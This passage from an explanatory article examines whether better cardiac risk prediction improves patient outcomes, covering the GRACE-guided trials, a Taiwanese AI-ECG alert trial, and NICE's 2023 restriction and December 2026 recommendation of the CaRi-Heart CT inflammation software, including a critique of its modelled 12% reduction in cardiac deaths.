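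A better explanation is that doctors often didn't follow the recommendations. In the GRACE hospitals in England, 40 of the 311 patients who met the criteria for angiography within 24 hours had it in that time (12.9%), compared with 11.9% in the other hospitals. Across the 24-hour and 72-hour groups, only about 31 more of the 1,440 GRACE patients had an angiogram on time than would have at the usual rate. Even if timely angiography had cut each of these patients' risk by a generous ten percentage points, it would have prevented about three events, when about 490 patients had one. That difference is too small for a trial of this size to detect. Gale and colleagues think that doctors may have been unsure about the evidence for early angiography, or may have overruled the score. The trial also used six-month risk to choose treatment in hospital, which they say may have encouraged less intensive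 care.

Gullick and colleagues interviewed 16 doctors, nurses and study coordinators at five of the Australian hospitals that used the form, before the analysts knew the trial's results. Staff mostly found the form easy to fill in, but busy emergency doctors saw it as an extra task, staff outside cardiology struggled with the terms, and junior doctors moved on to other posts. Many forms were poorly completed, and staff seldom brought the result into discussions about a patient. These problems could well have been worse elsewhere, because two of the hospitals with the lowest completion rates declined to take part.

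These trials tested whether hospitals would act on a GRACE score, so they don't count against its accuracy. But a more accurate successor would face the same obstacle. GRACE 3.0 moves more women into the high-risk group, but at hospitals where one high-risk patient in eight has an angiogram within a day, few of those women would be treated any sooner. Gullick and colleagues suggest calculating the score automatically and working more closely with emergency departments, which would remove the paperwork but wouldn't persuade a cardiologist who doubts that early angiography helps. That doctor would find another trial of early angiography, perhaps with patients chosen by predicted benefit, more convincing than a higher C-index.

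## Whether better prediction improves care, and how NICE judged CaRi-Heart

In the two trials of GRACE-guided care, in Australia and England, patients did about as well without the score as with it, largely because doctors who had it didn't change treatment much. A risk prediction can prevent a heart attack only if it leads a doctor to change the patient's treatment, the patient sticks to that treatment, and the treatment works in that patient.

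The benefit of better prediction can shrink at each step between the test result and the treatment's effect. Suppose 1,000 people have a heart scan, and a new tool rates 200 of them as high-risk whom doctors would otherwise have left without a statin. Untreated, 30 of the 200 will have an event within ten years. If a statin prevents a quarter of events, treating all 200 would prevent 7.5. But if doctors look at the result for 80% of the patients, prescribe a statin to 70% of those, and 60% of the people with a prescription keep taking it, only about a third of the 200 are treated, and the tool prevents about 2.5 events. If statins also work less well in these patients and prevent only 10% of events, the tool prevents about one.

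These losses also determine how large a trial has to be. If 80 of the 1,000 would have an event under usual care, a trial would need about 20,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of 7.5 events per 1,000, and about 180,000 for a reduction of 2.5.

### Testing the whole chain or each step

The direct way to find out whether a tool helps is to randomly assign patients, doctors or hospitals to care with or without it and compare the patients' outcomes. This tests every step at once and picks up unplanned effects, such as a doctor cancelling a useful test after seeing a low score.

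One such trial, in Taiwan, tested alerts from a neural network that read hospital patients' ECGs (Lin and colleagues, 2024, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*). When the network rated a patient as being at high risk of death, the doctor got a warning message and a report. The trial involved 39 doctors and 15,965 patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99).

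That is about one fewer death for every 140 patients, although the interval only just excludes no effect. The reduction came mainly from patients with high-risk ECGs (hazard ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.90). These patients also received more intensive care when their doctors had the alert, as expected if the prediction changed treatment. Among patients with high-risk ECGs, 0.2% of the alert group died of cardiac causes, against 2.4% of the others (hazard ratio 0.07, 0.01 to 0.56). This secondary result is hard to believe at face value because, with such a wide interval, it must depend on very few deaths.

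The Taiwanese researchers could run this trial because their outcome was fairly common and happened within three months. A statin works over many years, and few of the people who take one would die of heart disease in any given year without it.

The alternative is linked evidence, which combines separate studies of each step. One study might show that a tool predicts events and another that doctors change treatment when they see its result, while existing drug trials show how much the treatment lowers risk. An economic model then uses these results to estimate how many events the tool would prevent. This is faster and cheaper than a trial and can cover a whole lifetime, but it assumes that patients in one study would respond like patients in another. In the example above, the model would use the 25% reduction from the drug trials. If the true reduction for the 200 people was 10%, the model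 would estimate two and a half times the true benefit, and none of the separate studies would reveal the error.

### CaRi-Heart and the 2023 restriction

About 300,000 people in England have a CT scan of their coronary arteries each year, mostly because of chest pain. Around 80% of these scans find no significant narrowing, according to ICT&health's *NHS to deploy AI for earlier detection of heart attack risk* (2026), but some of those patients later have a heart attack. CaRi-Heart, software made by the University of Oxford spin-out Caristo Diagnostics, analyzes the same scan for signs of inflammation.

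Inflammation in the wall of an artery changes the fat around it, and CaRi-Heart measures this change as a Fat Attenuation Index (FAI) Score for each major coronary artery. A second algorithm, AI-Risk, combines these scores with the amount of arterial disease and standard risk factors to estimate the patient's chance of a fatal cardiac event within eight years. It rates a risk below 5% as low or medium, 5% to just under 10% as high, and 10% or more as very high. Someone with an AI-Risk estimate of 5% is in much more danger than someone with a QRISK3 score of 5%, because QRISK3 also counts non-fatal events.

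NICE's *CaRi-Heart for predicting cardiac risk in suspected coronary artery disease* (March 2023) limited the software to research. The committee accepted that the software probably improved the prediction of cardiac death, but only one study had measured this, in 3,912 people who had the scan.

The committee also doubted that that study's validation was truly external. The researchers had validated the model on a German dataset, and NICE's outside assessors suspected that the same data had contributed to the algorithm through an earlier study. The company replied that both studies had used the data only for validation. The assessors couldn't tell from the papers whether this was true.

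The study compared CaRi-Heart with a model that British doctors don't use, built from traditional risk factors and some features of the scan. British doctors look at the CT images alongside the patient's risk factors, and may use QRISK3 when the scan shows no coronary artery disease. The study therefore couldn't show how much CaRi-Heart would add to British care. QRISK3 isn't an ideal comparator either because, as one clinical expert told the committee, researchers have validated it in general practice but not in people sent for a scan because of chest pain.

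It was also unclear how doctors would act on the result. The company suggested starting statins in people with no coronary artery disease, raising the dose in those with mild disease, and adding drugs such as colchicine, an anti-inflammatory, in those with severe narrowing. But colchicine had no UK license for this purpose, and the clinical experts wanted better evidence before using newer, more expensive cholesterol drugs in these patients. NICE found no study that used a measure of coronary inflammation to choose treatment, and no data on whether patients did better after a CaRi-Heart result.

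The NICE committee recognized that a trial counting cardiac deaths would have to be very large and last many years, and that treatments might change in that time. It was willing to accept linked evidence instead, but judged that the existing studies didn't yet link choosing treatment based on inflammation to fewer cardiac events.

### What the new evidence showed by November 2025

NICE reviewed the guidance in November 2025 and found enough new evidence to justify a full update. The table shows how well that evidence covered each step.

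| Step | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CaRi-Heart predicts cardiac events | 3,393 UK patients | Predicted risks seemed too high in people with obstructive disease |
| Doctors change treatment | Doctors changed their plans for 45% of 744 patients | No comparison group, and the study predates the softer statin rule |
| Patients keep taking the drugs | None; the economic model assumed they all did | Some will stop |
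| The drugs work in these patients | A 2012 meta-analysis of statin trials | Its risk groups are not CaRi-Heart's |
| Fewer patients have events | No direct evidence | |

The UK study, published in *The Lancet* in 2024, addressed several of the committee's objections. AI-Risk predicted cardiac deaths and major adverse cardiac events in the whole group and in people without obstructive disease (narrowing severe enough to restrict blood flow). Adding it to QRISK3 and CAD-RADS 2.0, the scale radiologists use to grade coronary disease on these scans, improved the AUROC for both outcomes. This comparison is much more relevant to a British hospital than the one in the first study. But QRISK3 wasn't designed to predict cardiac death alone, which may have made it easier to improve on.

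The American College of Cardiology's *Inflammatory Risk and CV Events in Patients Without Obstructive CAD* (2024) reports good agreement between predicted and observed events in that study. NICE's reviewers saw overestimated risk in patients with obstructive disease, which a good overall result can hide. The American summary presents the results as a starting point for randomized trials of treatment in people with inflamed arteries.

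In the study of doctors' decisions, teams at four NHS trusts first recorded how they would treat each of 744 patients using the usual information, including QRISK3. They then read the CaRi-Heart report and recorded what they would change. They would have started a statin in 24% of patients, raised the dose in 13%, and added another drug in the 8% who were already on the highest statin dose. The added drugs were mostly colchicine. NICE does not recommend the changes made for this last group.

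These three groups add up to 45%, so every recorded change meant more treatment. If the report helped doctors target statins better, some patients with reassuring results might have been expected to get less treatment. A study like this can't separate the effect of accurate information from the effect of asking doctors to reconsider while they look at a report about hidden inflammation. A comparison group of doctors who reviewed each patient a second time without the report would have helped.

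The doctors also made these choices in 2021 and 2022, before NICE relaxed its 10% threshold for statins. Some of the 24% could now get a statin without the software, and NICE's reviewers noted that wider statin use could reduce the software's benefit.

A later NHS England pilot, with more than 1,600 participants, recorded prescriptions rather than stated plans. *Groundbreaking AI technology that predicts heart attack risk approved for NHS use*, from the NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre, reports that around half started a statin or moved to a higher dose after CaRi-Heart changed their estimated risk. The center helped to fund the research behind the software. The pilot is still running, and a count of prescriptions doesn't show how many patients would have received them anyway.

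### Where the 12% comes from

An economic model produced the most often quoted figure for CaRi-Heart, that it could prevent 12% of cardiac deaths among people who have the scan. Nobody has observed this reduction. The model combined the risks of the 3,393 UK patients, the changes doctors planned for the 744, and the effect of statins in the 2012 meta-analysis. It also estimated 11% fewer heart attacks, 4% fewer strokes and 4% fewer cases of heart failure over the patients' lifetimes.

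The University of Oxford team that developed the technology also did the modelling, so the modellers had an interest in a good result. That doesn't make the estimate wrong, but the estimate depends on choices that other researchers could have made differently. The model did follow the committee's advice in using a lifetime horizon. NICE reported in the 2023 consultation that the clinical experts preferred this because the outcome was cardiac death.

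The model assumed that every patient kept taking the prescribed treatment. It also had to match CaRi-Heart's three risk categories to the five in the meta-analysis, whose trials grouped people by their ordinary cardiovascular risk. The model can't show whether statins work as well in people whose risk comes from inflammation as in people whose risk comes from high cholesterol, which NICE called uncertain.

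Faisal (2026) reports in *NHS Approves AI That Predicts Heart Attacks a Decade in Advance* that the model predicts 129 fewer cardiac deaths per 5,000 patients but only 96 fewer heart attacks. Statin trials have generally found a larger proportional effect on heart attacks than on cardiac deaths, so one would expect the opposite. The difference may have a good explanation, such as deaths from heart failure or cardiac arrest, but an independent team rebuilding the model should check it.

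Faisal also reports that the modelling points to around 7,740 cardiac deaths prevented every year in England. That figure is 129/5,000 multiplied by 300,000, the number of people scanned in a year. Because the model follows patients for life, 7,740 is the total prevented over several decades among people scanned in a single year.

If 129 deaths are 12% of the total, then about 1,075 of every 5,000 patients, or more than one in five, would die of heart disease without CaRi-Heart, which is plausible over a lifetime but not over a year. The NHS could prevent 7,740 cardiac deaths a year only after decades of scanning 300,000 new people annually, and only if it used the software on all of them and every patient followed the treatment. Even then, most of the patients spared a cardiac death would die later of something else.

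The model estimates that CaRi-Heart adds an average of 0.21 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, or years of life weighted by health) per person scanned, equivalent to about 77 days in full health. At £700 per scan, it would cost the NHS £693 more per patient than standard care, or £3,244 per QALY gained. At each of the three prices tested, the extra cost is £7 less than the price of the software, so the modelled savings from prevented events slightly exceed the cost of the additional treatment.

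NICE has traditionally accepted costs of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, and CaRi-Heart's estimated cost is well below that. The Oxford team tried less favorable assumptions at the £700 price, including a statin effect half as large and half as many patients changing risk category, and the highest cost per QALY was £6,592. If costs stayed the same, the benefit could be a sixth of the estimate and the software would still cost about £20,000 per QALY. It could therefore be cost-effective even if the 12% figure is badly wrong.

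### The recommendation of December 2026

NICE began the update in March 2026. Its committee met in August and, according to NICE's timetable, was due to meet again on October 14 after a public consultation on the draft. The final guidance, published on December 2, recommends CaRi-Heart for people in England who have a cardiac CT scan after chest pain.

Faisal reports that NICE recommends routine use of CaRi-Heart for people whose scan shows no obstructive disease. For people whose scan does show it, NICE recommends use for three years while researchers collect more evidence. If the 80% figure holds, about 240,000 of each year's patients would be in the first group and 60,000 in the second.

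The split fits the evidence NICE had reviewed a year earlier. CaRi-Heart seemed to overestimate risk in people with obstructive disease. Many of those patients already have a strong reason to take a high-dose statin, so a higher risk estimate leaves doctors with few proven treatments to add. People without obstructive disease are less likely to be on a statin, so if the software finds they are at high risk, their doctor can offer one, which is cheap and effective.

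Three weeks before the guidance, on November 11, *JAMA Cardiology* published a study of 19,110 patients followed for a median of 6.7 years. It is more than five times the size of the earlier UK study and strengthens the evidence that inflammation around the arteries predicts cardiac events. Caristo Diagnostics announced it under the title *Caristo's CaRi-Heart FAI-Score Demonstrates Superior Prognostic Capability in Landmark Study* (2026). The title refers to the FAI-Score, which is one input to the AI-Risk estimate, so even a very good result for it wouldn't show that AI-Risk's percentages are correct. The study came out after the committee's last scheduled meeting, so it could have affected the recommendation only if members had seen the results before publication.

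### How the FDA's decision differs from NICE's

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized CaRi-Heart four months earlier. *FDA Grants De Novo Authorization for Coronary Inflammation Quantification Technology* (Hodson, 2026) reports the company's July 29 announcement. The De Novo route is for medical devices that carry low to moderate risk and have no equivalent on the market. The FDA assesses whether the evidence gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its stated use. Authorization lets the company sell the device in the United States, but it doesn't mean that doctors should use it or that insurers will pay for it.

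NICE advises on whether a health service should use a product that companies can often already sell. NICE's *CaRi-Heart for predicting cardiac risk in adults with suspected coronary artery disease* (2026), the scope for the update, says that routine-use assessments cover products that meet a national need and may suit widespread use in the NHS. The committee therefore had to consider current British care, the treatments available and the cost. The FDA could reasonably be satisfied with evidence that a device measures inflammation soundly and that the measurement relates to risk, but NICE also needed reason to think patients would benefit.

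In 2023, patients in Britain could already buy a CaRi-Heart analysis privately for £495 per scan, while NICE was advising the NHS to use it only in research.

The company's announcement also states that nearly half of first heart attacks happen in people classified as low-risk by traditional assessments. Even if that is right, it doesn't show how many of those heart attacks CaRi-Heart would predict. The low-risk group is so large that it can have many heart attacks even though each person's risk is low, and most people in it will never have a heart CT scan.

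### Recommending without an outcome trial

The case for NICE's decision is strongest for people without obstructive disease. The software uses a scan the patient has already had, so it adds no radiation and no extra test appointment. Statins have been tested in many large trials, and the clinical experts in 2023 thought the evidence for starting them or raising the dose was good. A trial long enough to count cardiac deaths could delay a useful tool by a decade, and that delay would do harm if the model is even partly right. The cost per QALY is also low enough to leave plenty of room for error.

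But the reasons for trusting statins are also reasons to question whether doctors need the software to prescribe them. The 2023 committee noted evidence that statins may help everyone, with or without coronary artery disease. The NHS could offer a statin to everybody who has the scan, which would cost far less than paying for the analysis as well. One published scenario assumes that doctors fully follow the older statin guideline, but none assumes that every patient is offered a statin. Offering everyone a statin corresponds to the "treat everyone" line on a decision curve, which a predictor has to beat. CaRi-Heart might well do so, since many people don't want a daily tablet without a good reason, and a personal result could persuade those who need one most. A low result could also lead some people to refuse a statin that would have helped them.

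*The Coronary Artery Inflammation Controversy* (Topol, 2026) discusses a large trial in which an anti-inflammatory drug failed to reduce heart events. Topol, a cardiologist, suggests that the blood markers researchers had relied on may not reflect inflammation in the arteries, and that a CT measure could do better. This is possible, but until a trial tests it, a high FAI-Score is a reason to consider a statin and only a weak reason to prescribe an anti-inflammatory drug.

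The failed trial doesn't count directly against CaRi-Heart's main use, which is to prompt more statin treatment. It does show why prediction and prevention need separate evidence, since a marker can identify people at high risk even if treating what it measures doesn't help them.

The size of an outcome trial is also less of an obstacle for the NHS than for most health systems. Suppose 5% of scanned patients die of cardiac causes within eight years, and CaRi-Heart reduces those deaths by 12%. A trial would need about 20,000 patients in each group, or seven weeks of England's scans in total. If the reduction in practice were only 6%, it would need about 80,000 in each group, or little more than half a year of scans. Randomizing whole hospitals would require more patients, because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. National records could identify deaths and heart attacks,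 and counting both would give results sooner than counting deaths alone.

Such a trial needn't delay the rollout. NICE's review estimated the cost of adoption by assuming the NHS would use CaRi-Heart for 2% of scans in the first year and 20% in the fifth. At that pace most hospitals would be waiting for it, so the NHS could choose at random which get it first. Collecting data for three years on patients with obstructive disease would be less informative than a trial. It can show whether the predicted risks are too high and which drugs doctors add, but without a comparison group it can't show whether those drugs prevented any deaths.
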